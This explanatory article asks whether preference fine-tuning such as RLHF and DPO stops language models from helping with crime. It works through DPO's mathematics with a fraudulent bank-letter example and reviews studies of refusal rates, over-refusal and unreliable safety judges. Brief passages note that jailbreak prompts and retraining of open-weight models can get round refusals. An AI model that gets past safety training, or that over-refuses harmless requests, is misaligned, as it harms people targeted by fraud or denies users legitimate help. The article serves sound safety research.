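# Does preference-based fine-tuning, such as direct preference optimisation, prevent language models from facilitating crime or harm?

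## What is preference-based fine-tuning, and what would it mean for it to prevent harm?

Preference-based fine-tuning trains a language model on comparisons between answers. A person or another model marks one of two answers to the same prompt as better, and training then makes answers like that one more probable. Developers use it to make chatbots clearer, better at following instructions, and more likely to refuse requests for help with fraud, violence or hacking. Its two best-known forms are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), introduced in 2017, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced in 2023.

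### How a text predictor becomes an assistant

A chatbot begins as a base model, which has learned only to predict text. Developers train it on a vast amount of writing, adjusting its parameters so that it gives high probability to the token (a word or a piece of one) that comes next. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI whose first stage of training used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that predicting the next token of a web page is a different goal from helping a user safely. A base model that receives a question may continue with more questions, because web pages often do. It also isn't trained to refuse requests, and *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a study of safety training across many languages,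 found refusal rates near zero in base models.

Next comes supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers train the model to imitate example answers. For InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that set the pattern for later assistants, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and built a set of roughly 13,000 prompts with example answers. If some of the examples are refusals, the model learns to refuse before it is trained on any comparisons. Preference training may therefore be only partly responsible when a finished chatbot declines to help a fraudster.

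SFT gives the model only examples of what to write. Preference optimisation, the third step in training, also shows it what to avoid. Olmo 3 goes through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning that includes tasks whose answers a program can check. These three stages took about 9 of the 56 days of training that Ettinger and colleagues report for their 32-billion-parameter model. The remaining days were spent on learning from text, so such a model has already been trained on whatever its data contain about how frauds work before anyone teaches it what to refuse.

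### A pair in which the refusal wins

Suppose a user asks for a letter that pretends to be from a bank and urges the reader to send account details. One answer is a convincing letter. The other is a refusal that explains the letter would be used to defraud someone and offers to describe how to recognise such letters. A labeller marks the refusal as better. The prompt, the two answers and the label make one preference pair. Researchers usually call the preferred answer "chosen" and the other "rejected", as Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025) do in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*.

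By the ordinary standards of helpfulness, the labeller picked the worse answer by preferring the refusal to the fluent letter. In many other pairs, about letters to landlords and employers, the fluent letter would win. The model therefore learns an exception from the fraud pair, but the pair doesn't record why the labeller preferred the refusal. The model has to infer what the refused requests have in common by comparing across pairs, and it could learn to refuse "letters meant to deceive" or something much cruder, such as "letters from banks".

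Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give a real safety pair in *Index SLM Technical Report*, which describes Index-1.9B, a small model from the Chinese video company Bilibili. The prompt asks how to create a harmful computer virus, and the chosen answer is a refusal. They first used refusals written by people as the chosen answers and the SFT model's own responses as the rejected answers. The human refusals were so unlike the model's own prose that training towards them raised the refusal rate and damaged what the model had learned before. They then instructed the SFT model to refuse and used its refusals as the chosen answers, which avoided both problems. The wording of the chosen answer seems to matter, as well as which answer is chosen.

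The losing answer can also be hard to get. *How I Aligned Your Model* drew both answers from the model in training and found that most harmful prompts gave no pair, because after SFT the model never complied with them and so produced no harmful answer to reject. It deliberately used no harmful answers from another model.

### Who decides which answer is better

For InstructGPT, human contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, and any two of them agreed about 73% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues prioritised helpfulness during training, even when a user had asked for something potentially harmful, and prioritised truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final evaluation. A model can therefore go through this kind of preference training and be taught very little about refusing harmful requests.

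A month later, Anthropic made harmlessness a separate training target. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) collected two sets of comparisons. In one, crowdworkers asked for help with ordinary tasks and chose the better of two answers. In the other, they tried to get the model to do harmful things, such as help plan a bank robbery, and marked the *more* harmful answer. The researchers mostly let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. A scoring model trained mainly on one set did much worse than chance on the other. This is the same conflict as in the bank letter, on a larger scale, and training on a mixture of the two sets largely resolved it.

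Later that year, Anthropic replaced human harmlessness labels with labels from a model. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wrote on the order of ten principles and had a model answer a multiple-choice question about which response in each pair was better according to a given principle. People still labelled helpfulness. The values in the harmlessness training therefore came from whoever wrote the principles and from how the model interpreted them.

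Some current pipelines have moved further from human judgement. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes the preference data for Olmo 3. In 125,000 of the pairs, a 32-billion-parameter model wrote the chosen answer and a model about a fiftieth of its size wrote the rejected one, on the heuristic that the larger model writes better. For another part of the data, GPT-4.1 picked the chosen and rejected answers from those written by a pool of 23 models. Choosing answers by model size does not take harm into account, unless the larger model happens to refuse more sensibly than the small one. This may be connected to the rise in unsafe answers from Olmo 3 at the DPO step, reported in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), though by the end of training they were still well below the base model's level.

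### RLHF and DPO

RLHF began with video games and simulated robots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to train behaviour that people can recognise but cannot easily demonstrate or write down as a formula, such as a simulated robot's backflip. They showed people two clips, each a second or two long, and asked which looked better. One neural network learned to predict those choices, and a second learned to act in ways that the first scored highly. The robot learned to backflip from about an hour of human feedback.

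The version for language models works in the same two stages. Developers first train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score, to score preferred answers higher than rejected ones. The language model then generates new answers to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, most often proximal policy optimisation (PPO), makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point, a frozen copy called the reference model, and a setting called β (beta) controls the strength of the penalty. The penalty is needed because the reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and a language model that moves far enough from its starting point can learn to produce nonsense that scores well.

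DPO trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, *Direct Preference Optimization*, 2023). For each pair, training raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, measuring both against the reference model. The adjustment is largest when the model ranks the two in the wrong order. The method rests on a proof that the trained language model can itself be interpreted as a reward model. DPO is also much less work than PPO because it doesn't have to generate new answers during fine-tuning, as the engineers' overview *Large Language Models* (2026) notes. Li and colleagues needed a single pass through their roughly 100,000 pairs, with β at 0.1.

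The saving has a drawback for preventing harm. In RLHF, the model may produce a new kind of harmful answer during training, and if the reward model recognises it, the answer gets a low score and becomes less likely. Standard DPO trains on a fixed collection of answer pairs, so it doesn't directly correct a kind of harm that is missing from them. Some later variants of DPO collect new answers during training, and Liu and colleagues survey many of them. Both RLHF and DPO make the kinds of answers labelled as better more likely, whether or not those answers help with crime.

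### How researchers count refusals and failures

The simplest measure is the refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that a model declines. The attack success rate is the share that get a harmful answer, and researchers use the term even when the "attack" is a plain question. The two rates need not add up to 100%, because a model can neither refuse nor help, for example by answering the request for a bank letter with vague remarks about correspondence.

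A useless model can score very well on either number. Bai and colleagues give the example in *Constitutional AI* of an assistant that replies "I don't know" to everything, which is harmless but useless. Researchers therefore also measure over-refusal, which means declining a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. For example, a model might refuse to help a bank employee write a genuine letter to customers. Researchers test for over-refusal with a separate set of innocent prompts, and a safety result without such a test is hard to interpret.

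Tests also need a way to decide which answers are harmful. Because they produce thousands of answers, researchers commonly use a second language model as the judge. In *SARSteer* (2025), a study of models that take spoken input, people reassessed 500 answers without seeing the judge's verdicts. The judge had missed 3 unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 43 safe ones, so it made the models look more dangerous than they were. All 43 began with a clear refusal and then discussed the topic harmlessly, for example by explaining how to prevent the crime.

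*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) is more pessimistic, finding that judges were on average only slightly better than chance when compared with human labels on 6,442 answers from adversarial tests, which use prompts meant to trick a model into helping. Much of the apparent success of some popular attacks came from judges wrongly marking answers as harmful. A bad judge can even reverse the ranking of two models. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) cites a test of one attack in which a rule-based judge put the success rate at 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge put it at 64% and 36%. Small differences between models, or between papers that used different judges, are therefore weak evidence. A fall from, say, 40% to 4% under the same judge is much harder to explain by judging errors.

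### Three meanings of "prevent", and three kinds of user

The claim that preference training prevents harm can mean three things, which need quite different evidence. The weakest is that a model gives fewer harmful answers after the training than before. A before-and-after test can support this if the judge rates harmfulness accurately.

A stronger claim is that the model gives *no* harmful answers. One counterexample refutes it, and no finite test can prove it, because some prompts will always be untested. At a fixed rate, the number of harmful answers also grows with use. A service that answers 1% of a million harmful requests gives 10,000 harmful answers.

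Most people probably care whether *fewer crimes* take place with the model's help. That depends on facts outside the model, such as whether a fraudulent letter would have fooled anyone, whether the fraudster sent it, and whether he could have got it elsewhere. Ouyang and colleagues first asked their labellers whether an answer was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the text. They note that toxic writing does damage in a public chatbot but might be useful to someone building a filter for it. Conversely, a fraudster can ask for a polite reminder from a bank to its customers, without mentioning fraud, and get a letter that no labeller would have rejected.

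The answer may also depend on the user. Some people type a harmful request plainly and give up, or go elsewhere, when the model declines. Preference pairs mostly describe this situation, so one would expect the training to work best here. Others write adversarial prompts, often called jailbreaks, which disguise or reframe a request to get an answer that the model has learned to withhold. Anthropic's crowdworkers made amateur attempts at this when they baited the model about bank robberies, and those attempts went into the training data, but a determined attacker looks for approaches that the crowdworkers did not think of.

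Some users can also retrain the model. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and continue training it on pairs, or plain examples, of their own choosing, and some companies sell a similar service for models they keep on their own servers. This further training might change what the model refuses. With Olmo 3, users don't even have to retrain the model to avoid refusals. Ettinger and colleagues released it from every stage of training so that others could study and customise it, and this includes the base model, which SFT and DPO had not yet taught to refuse anything.

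## What does it mean to say that a language model is secretly a reward model?

The phrase comes from the subtitle of the paper in which Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO. It means that the trained model and the reference model together define a reward for any answer. This implicit reward is β times the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's probability under the trained model to its probability under the reference model. If RLHF used this reward, the best model it could find would be the trained model itself. The word "secretly" means only that anyone who has both models can compute the reward. It doesn't imply that the network contains a component that checks each answer before the user sees it.

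The proof does not establish that a model will avoid harmful answers, even if labellers preferred refusals and the model has absorbed their preferences as a reward. The derivation shows where this inference fails.

### Turning choices into scores

DPO begins with an assumption about labellers, the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. Every answer has a hidden score, its reward, and a labeller who compares two answers is more likely to choose the one with the higher reward. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, then

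P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)) turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give each answer a 50% chance of winning. A gap of 1 gives the better answer a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%.

Suppose the request for a letter that pretends to be from a bank has only three possible answers: a refusal with a reward of 1, a vague and half-helpful letter with a reward of 0, and a convincing letter with a reward of −1. Labellers then choose the refusal over the half-helpful letter 73% of the time and over the convincing letter 88% of the time. In RLHF, developers fit a reward model by looking for the scores that make the labellers' actual choices most probable. The Plackett-Luce model generalises these choice probabilities to rankings of more than two answers, and the rest of the derivation works for it too.

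### The best model under a penalty

RLHF then searches for the language model that maximises

average reward − β × KL divergence from the reference model.

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far training has moved the model. It is the average of log(p(y)/p₀(y)) over the answers y that the trained model gives, where p(y) is the trained model's probability of giving y and p₀(y) is the reference model's.

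Suppose the reference model refuses to write the bank letter with probability 0.2, half-helps with probability 0.2 and fully helps with probability 0.6, and that β is 0.5. If training changes nothing, the average reward is −0.4 and there is no penalty, so the total is −0.4. A model that always refuses earns a reward of 1, but its divergence of about 1.61 reduces the total to 0.20. The highest possible total is about 0.28, which a model gets by refusing 84% of the time, half-helping 11% of the time and fully helping 5% of the time, so the best-scoring model still occasionally writes the fraudulent letter.

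The best mixture comes from a formula that researchers knew before DPO:

p(y) = p₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

The exponential raises or lowers each answer's reference probability according to its reward. The normaliser, Z, is the sum of p₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. In the example, the exponential factors are 7.39, 1 and 0.135. Multiplying them by 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 gives 1.478, 0.2 and 0.081, so Z is 1.759. Dividing by Z gives new probabilities of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.05.

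Rafailov and colleagues prove that no model can score higher on the objective than one that matches the formula's probabilities. They rewrite the objective as β log Z minus β times the KL divergence between the trained model and the formula's probabilities. Training can't change the first term. The divergence in the second is never negative, and it is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical.

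A full answer is now rare, but a user can ask again. With a probability of 0.046 on each try, 20 independent tries give about a 61% chance of at least one convincing letter. A smaller β weakens the penalty and lets the rewards move the model further:

| β | Refuses | Half-helps | Fully helps | Chance of at least one full answer in 20 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 99% |
| 0.5 | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 61% |
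| 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.001 | 2% |
| 0.1 | more than 0.9999 | 0.00005 | 0.000000006 | about 1 in 8 million |

Rafailov and colleagues used a β of 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarising forum posts, so the setting in the bottom row is realistic. But the odds in that row assume a perfectly fitted reward and perfect training, so a real model is unlikely to refuse that reliably.

A small β also amplifies mistakes in the scores, which is a reason not to make it tiny. Suppose the fraudster disguises his request as a routine customer notice, and the scores are reversed, with 1 for the convincing letter and −1 for the refusal. The optimal model then writes the letter 95% of the time at a β of 0.5, and more than 99.99% of the time at 0.1.

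### How the normaliser cancels

DPO rests on running the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the probabilities:

r(y) = β log(p(y)/p₀(y)) + β log Z.

The first term is the implicit reward. The second, β log Z, is hard to calculate because Z requires a sum over every text the model could write. However, Z is the same for every answer to a given prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two answers' rewards, so β log Z cancels out.

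In the bank letter example, with β at 0.5, the implicit rewards of the three answers at the optimum are about 0.72, −0.28 and −1.28. The original rewards were 1, 0 and −1. Every score has fallen by the same amount, β log Z, which is about 0.28, so the gaps between them are unchanged. The implicit rewards therefore predict the same choices by labellers as the original rewards.

This means that developers can skip the reward model. They can put the language model's own probabilities into the Bradley-Terry formula and adjust the language model until the labellers' choices become as probable as possible. Writing s(y) for the implicit reward β log(p(y)/p₀(y)), the DPO loss for one preference pair is

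loss = −log σ(s(chosen) − s(rejected)).

At the start of training, the model is identical to the reference model, so both implicit rewards are 0 and every pair has a loss of log 2, about 0.69. The loss falls to 0.13 if the chosen answer's implicit reward becomes 2 higher than the rejected answer's, and rises to 2.13 if it becomes 2 lower.

### What one training step does

The gradient is the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters would raise the loss fastest, and training moves the parameters the opposite way. For one pair, the gradient of the DPO loss is

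−β × σ(s(rejected) − s(chosen)) × [∇ log p(chosen) − ∇ log p(rejected)].

The term in square brackets raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The σ in front is a weight between 0 and 1. It is 0.5 at the start of training, near 0 when the implicit rewards rank the pair correctly by a wide margin, and near 1 when they rank it incorrectly by a wide margin. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler method without this weight could cause a model to degenerate.

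The weight also determines where training settles. Suppose 100 labellers compare the refusal with the convincing letter, and 88 choose the refusal and 12 the letter. Once the gap between the implicit rewards reaches 2, each of the 88 pairs pushes towards refusing with a weight of about 0.12, and each of the 12 pushes the other way with a weight of about 0.88. The two groups cancel out, so the gap stays at 2, as the Bradley-Terry model requires for an 88–12 split.

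If all 100 labellers choose the refusal, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, and its minimum lies at an infinite gap. Labellers may well be unanimous about blatant requests for help with crime. An infinite gap would leave the rejected letter with no probability, but the refusal can also become less likely as the gap grows, as long as the letter's probability falls faster. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which the implicit rewards headed towards infinity and even preferred answers ended up with almost no probability. The survey *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) also reports that DPO easily overfits its pairs, and describes a variant, identity preference optimisation (IPO), that limits how large the gap can grow.

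### What Theorem 1 states

DPO drops the separate reward model, but Theorem 1 in the DPO paper shows that it can still represent the same kinds of preferences, at least when the language model is flexible enough to give any probabilities to any answers.

The theorem needs a notion of when two rewards count as the same. Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt:

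r(x, y) − r′(x, y) = f(x),

where x is the prompt and y the answer. Adding 100 points to every answer to the bank-letter prompt produces an equivalent reward, but adding 100 points only to the refusal doesn't. Equivalent rewards predict the same choices by labellers, because the added amount cancels in every comparison. They also lead to the same optimal model, because the added amount multiplies every term in the formula by the same factor, and Z grows by that factor too.

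Rafailov and colleagues then prove in Theorem 1 that every class of equivalent rewards contains a reward of the form β log(p(y|x)/p₀(y|x)), provided that β is positive and the reference model gives every answer some probability. They also prove that each class contains only one such reward. In the bank letter example, its scores are 0.72, −0.28 and −1.28.

The language model can represent with its own probabilities any preferences that a separate reward model could represent with scores, and the best model for those preferences is the same one that RLHF is designed to find. DPO therefore shares the main strength of RLHF, which is that people can use it to teach distinctions they recognise but can't write down as a rule. If the pairs consistently favour refusing to help with fraud, an ideal run of DPO would teach the model to refuse.

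*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) confirms that DPO and RLHF reach the same optimum when data are unlimited, training is exact, and both the reward model and the language model are flexible enough. It also shows that DPO does at least as well as RLHF when only the reward model is too limited, because RLHF then trains towards faulty scores. This could matter in practice, since InstructGPT used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to train a language model with 175 billion. When only the language model is too limited, RLHF does at least as well as DPO. There is therefore no general reason to expect DPO to be less safe than RLHF.

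However, the result applies to any model that gives every answer some probability, whether or not the model is well behaved. Such a model is the optimum for a reward equal to β times the logarithm of the ratio between its probability for an answer and the reference model's. A model retrained to write fraudulent letters would therefore also be "secretly a reward model", and its implicit reward would favour fraudulent letters.

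### What the reward leaves out

The derivation does not involve any measure of harm. The reward is whatever score best fits the labels, and the labels don't record the labellers' reasons. If labellers chose the refusal because it was more polite, the score will reflect politeness, and the derivation will still be valid.

Labellers also disagree. A bank's security trainer might want a realistic example of a fraudulent letter to teach staff, but most labellers would reject it. Liu and colleagues point out that standard DPO treats annotators as if they shared the same preferences, which tends to skew the model towards the majority. The majority is probably right about clear cases of crime, but the preference pairs don't show which cases are clear.

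A second gap is that the scores have no absolute level, because adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a prompt gives an equivalent reward. Labels can establish that a refusal is better than a convincing letter, but not that the letter is dangerous, or that it is more dangerous than some answer to a different prompt. Explicit reward models have the same defect. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) explains that comparisons can determine a reward only up to a shift that depends on the prompt.

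A developer therefore can't use the labels to justify a rule such as "block every answer that scores below −1". The trained model also can't make *every* answer to a prompt less likely than it was under the reference model, because each model's probabilities add up to 1. At least one answer must have an implicit reward of zero or more. If every answer the model could give would help the fraudster, the least helpful of them could still get a positive score.

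Finally, even at the ideal optimum, any answer that the reference model could give remains possible for any finite reward and any positive β. This is because the formula multiplies each reference probability by an exponential, which is always above zero, and divides by a finite Z. The probability of the convincing letter in the example therefore never reaches zero, however small β becomes. The optimum supports the weakest claim about preventing harm, that harmful answers become less frequent, but not the claim that they never occur.

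The size of this reduction depends heavily on the reference model. Suppose it had refused to write the bank letter only 0.1% of the time, half-helped 20% of the time and fully helped the rest. With the same rewards and β at 0.5, the optimal model would refuse about 2% of the time and write the convincing letter 34% of the time. Even with correct labels and perfect training, the model would be 15 times as likely to write the letter as to refuse. Preference training starts from a much better position when SFT has already taught the model to refuse.

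Yang and colleagues make this dependence their main objection to DPO. They show that the log-odds of the preferred answer at the optimum equal its log-odds under the reference model plus the reward gap divided by β. If the reference model favours the wrong answer strongly enough, the optimum does too. They also argue that DPO and RLHF are equivalent if and only if this never happens for any pair in the data. That claim seems too strong, because Shi and colleagues prove that the methods share an optimum without any such condition. Yang and colleagues' own formula also gives the same log-odds for a perfect run of either method, so the real danger they describe applies to RLHF as well.

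### What the proof assumes

The derivation assumes that a single set of scores can explain the labellers' choices. In *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), Wills, Li and colleagues study what happens when it can't. No scores can explain a cycle, in which labellers prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Scores can also fail when the ranking is consistent. Suppose labellers choose the refusal over the half-helpful letter 73% of the time, and the half-helpful letter over the convincing one 73% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model then predicts that they will choose the refusal over the convincing letter 88% of the time. If they do so 99% of the time, because they find vague letters hard to judge and convincing ones easy, no scores fit all three comparisons. Wills and colleagues prove that a larger model can't fix this mismatch, because it comes from the use of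 scores. An explicit reward model that uses the same formula would have the same problem.

The formula for the optimum also assumes that the language model can assign any probabilities to answers, which a real neural network can't. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show that DPO then finds the closest reward that the network can express, and that which reward is closest depends on how often each comparison appears in the data. They construct an example with three answers and a model whose only adjustable parameter raises the probability of the second-best answer as it lowers that of the best. Most of the pairs compare the second-best answer with the worst, so DPO makes the second-best answer more likely. This makes the best answer less likely and reduces the average reward to below its level before training. It happens even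 with unlimited data and labels that follow the Bradley-Terry model perfectly.

If the best answer is a refusal and the second-best is a vague letter, training on a dataset full of comparisons between vague and convincing letters could reduce refusals through this mechanism. The example proves that this failure is possible, but not how common it is in networks with billions of parameters, which are much more flexible than the model in the example. RLHF with an accurate reward model would avoid the failure because its second stage optimises average reward directly.

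A more practical problem is that the pairs cover only a small share of the answers a model could give. Song and colleagues note that the claim that DPO equals RLHF often assumes the implicit reward is correct for every prompt and every answer, which they call unrealistic. At best, the error will be small on average for answers like those in the data. They prove that this isn't enough, again with three answers. If the reference model only ever refuses or writes the vague letter, no pair will contain the convincing one. DPO might then learn implicit rewards for the other two answers that are each only 0.05 too low. With β at 0.5, both answers would have about 10% less probability than they should, and this missing probability can go to the convincing letter. With β at 0.1, the same error would free up 39%.

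The DPO loss can't correct this from its fixed pairs. RLHF would, because its penalty is averaged over the model's own answers and becomes infinite if the model gives an answer that the reference model never gives. A real language model gives every possible text at least a tiny probability, so strictly speaking every answer is covered. But the guarantee that Song and colleagues prove for DPO weakens as the reference probabilities shrink, and it may be worthless for a long and unusual answer. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) similarly argues that DPO recovers the optimum only on the kinds of answers in its data, and that a dataset fixed in advance is unlikely to contain enough of them for the largest models.

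DPO can also need more pairs than RLHF to reach the same accuracy. Shi and colleagues construct a task in which d features describe each answer but only k of them affect the reward. With n pairs, DPO's error shrinks no faster than d/n, while a reward model trained on the assumption that few features matter can reach an error of roughly (k log d)/n. The difference would be large if harmfulness depended on a handful of features among thousands, but it may not depend on so few.

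All these results concern the model that minimises the loss, and developers stop training well before they reach it. Until then, a lower loss guarantees only that the chosen answers have, on the whole, become more likely relative to the rejected ones than they were under the reference model. Wills and colleagues stress that both answers can still become less likely, and that the rejected answer can remain the more likely of the two. For example, if training raises the model's rate of refusing to write the bank letter from 20% to 30% and lowers its rate of fully helping from 60% to 50%, the implicit reward now ranks the refusal above the convincing letter, as the labellers did, but the model still writes the letter more often than it refuses.

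## Does a model that ranks the safe answer higher also give it?

A model that ranks the safe answer higher may not give it. Suppose the reference model refuses to write the bank letter with probability 0.01, writes a convincing letter with probability 0.90, and gives vague answers the rest of the time. After DPO with β at 0.1, it refuses with probability 0.05 and writes the letter with probability 0.60. The implicit reward is 0.1 × log(0.05/0.01), or about 0.16, for refusing and 0.1 × log(0.60/0.90), or about −0.04, for writing the letter. The reward for refusing is now higher by about 0.20, as the labellers wanted, yet the model writes the fraudulent letter twelve times as often as it refuses.

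The training had some effect, since the model previously helped 90 times as often as it refused. But the implicit reward measures only how much training changed the probabilities, while the answer a user gets depends on the probabilities after training.

### Perfect ranking, little change in behaviour

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, prove that this can happen on every prompt at once. They consider tasks in which every answer is either correct or incorrect, and show that an implicit reward can score each correct answer at least δ higher than each incorrect one while the total probability of correct answers grows by at most a factor of exp(δ/β) (Theorem 1).

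The proof constructs such a model by multiplying the reference model's probability for every correct answer by exp(δ/β), leaving the incorrect answers alone, and rescaling so that the total is 1. Rescaling shifts all the implicit rewards for a prompt by the same amount, so the margin between correct and incorrect answers is exactly δ. With β at 0.1 and a margin of 0.2, the factor is about 7.4. If refusals are the correct answers and have a total probability of 1% in the reference model, they end at about 7%, even though every refusal now has a higher implicit reward than every other answer. Starting from 50%, they would end at 88%.

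A margin of 1 at the same β allows a factor of about 22,000, enough to raise a refusal rate from 1% to more than 99%. The theorem therefore shows that ranking accuracy is a poor test of whether DPO models refuse, because it counts a tiny margin and a huge one as equally correct. It doesn't show that the models fail to refuse.

Razin and colleagues tested the idea on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but hard to find. They trained Pythia-1B, a small open model, on 1,000 networks of ten points, each paired with one valid route and one invalid one. On 200 new networks, the implicit reward was higher for the valid route 99.3% of the time. They then asked the same model to write one route for each network in the training and test sets, and none of its routes were valid.

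Applying this to refusals is an inference, because the experiments included no safety data. Refusals are also easy to write, unlike Hamiltonian cycles. A model that ranks refusals correctly but rarely gives them does so only because they started out improbable and training didn't raise their probability enough.

Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026), in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, report three failed attempts to use DPO to stop a small Brazilian Portuguese model from complying with harmful requests. In one attempt, the reward margin on the training pairs reached what they call a perfect 1.0, but the answers the model wrote did not change at all. At least one attempt used pairs from an existing dataset, with no answers from the model itself, and changing the probabilities of texts a model would hardly ever write may have little effect on the ones it does write. Menezes and colleagues eventually got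 the model to refuse with a further round of SFT on safety examples. This evidence is thin because it comes from one family of small models, and two of the three attempts were on the first generation, which was tested with only 16 harmful prompts.

*Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) reports a better outcome in Hausa. After SFT followed by DPO, the model refused every harmful test prompt. However, 94–95% of the refusals were of low linguistic quality, whereas after SFT alone, 32–45% of the responses to harmful prompts were of medium or high quality. The study attributes the low quality to DPO's objective, which rewards ranking a refusal above the harmful answer but does not reward fluent Hausa.

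### Why DPO rarely reverses a wrong ranking

One can also measure the share of pairs in which the trained model gives the chosen answer a higher probability than the rejected one, without using the implicit reward. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this the ranking accuracy in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*. They consider it more relevant in practice than the accuracy of the implicit reward, because the model's answers are drawn from its probabilities.

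They compared several open models with an ideal, which is the ranking accuracy that a perfect run of DPO or RLHF would reach from the same reference model. For each pair, the ideal odds of the chosen answer against the rejected one are

(odds under the reference model) × (α/(1 − α))^(1/β),

where α is the share of people who prefer the chosen answer. In the opening example, the reference odds of refusing against helping are 1 to 90. If 88% of labellers prefer the refusal and β is 0.1, the second factor is about 450 million, so the ideal model would refuse about five million times as often as it helped. Even a 62% majority would be enough to put the refusal ahead.

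The real models fell far short of the ideal. The table gives Chen and colleagues' results on one set of preference pairs, with the median ideal over a range of β. A longer text has a lower probability because it contains more tokens, and the length-adjusted columns correct for this.

| Model | Actual | Ideal | Actual, length-adjusted | Ideal, length-adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B DPO | 42% | 99% | 54% | 98% |
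| Tulu 2 DPO 7B | 42% | 99% | 53% | 97% |
| Gemma 7B IT | 40% | 93% | 54% | 73% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 40% | 99% | 53% | 97% |

The gaps range from 19 to 59 percentage points. Their explanation is that the DPO loss can fall a long way without reversing any ranking. If the reference model makes the rejected answer exp(c) times as probable as the chosen one, the trained model ranks the pair correctly only when its loss on that pair is −log σ(βc) or lower. For the bank letter, c is log 90, or about 4.5, so the loss has to fall from its starting value of 0.69 to 0.49. In the opening example it has fallen only to 0.60.

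The ranking is much harder to correct when the answers are longer. Suppose both answers have 200 tokens, and each token of the rejected answer is on average 1.28 times as probable as its counterpart in the chosen one. Then c is about 50, and the loss would have to fall to 0.007. DPO also gives every pair the same weight at the start of training, however badly the reference model ranks it.

Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. In the Pythia run they describe in most detail, they tracked 1,000 training pairs. When the loss on held-out data was lowest, which is when a developer would normally stop training, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model had ranked wrongly. It had mostly widened the margin on pairs that the model already ranked correctly. The pairs that were hard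 to correct tended to be longer, and the easy ones had clearer preferences. Rankings for clear-cut requests for help with crime may therefore be easier than average to correct, at least when the answers are short.

Ranking accuracy compares the probabilities of two particular texts, so a score of 40% doesn't mean that a model gives the worse answer 60% of the time. A model could give one specific refusal a lower probability than one specific fraudulent letter and still refuse nearly always. Length also distorts the unadjusted figures. In most preference data the chosen answer is the longer one, which lowers the accuracy. But a refusal is often shorter than the harmful answer it's paired with, so on safety pairs the distortion could make a model look better than it is. Chen and colleagues don't recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality.

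They also compared ranking accuracy with the win rate, the share of a model's own answers that a judge (here GPT-4) prefers to those of another model. Early in DPO training, the two rose together. Later, as the model moved further from the reference model, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell, even though the loss on test data was still improving. They suspect that increasing the margins too much damages the general writing ability the model gained in its first stage of training. To find out whether a model refuses harmful requests, a developer therefore has to give it such requests and read its answers.

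### Explicit and implicit reward models

Ranking still matters, because a reward that scores harmful answers wrongly will train a model badly. An explicit reward model and an implicit one can start from the same network and learn from the same pairs with the same loss. The explicit model adds an output layer that converts the network's internal representation of the whole answer into a score, while the implicit one computes its score from the probabilities of the answer's tokens.

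Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared explicit and implicit reward models on Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B. They trained each kind on one of three preference datasets, then tested it on held-out pairs from that dataset and on pairs from five others. On pairs from the training dataset, the two kinds were about equal, and the explicit model was ahead in 52% of the experiments. On the other datasets, the explicit model was ahead in more than 90% of the experiments, and the implicit model's accuracy was lower by 3 percentage points on average and by 7 at most.

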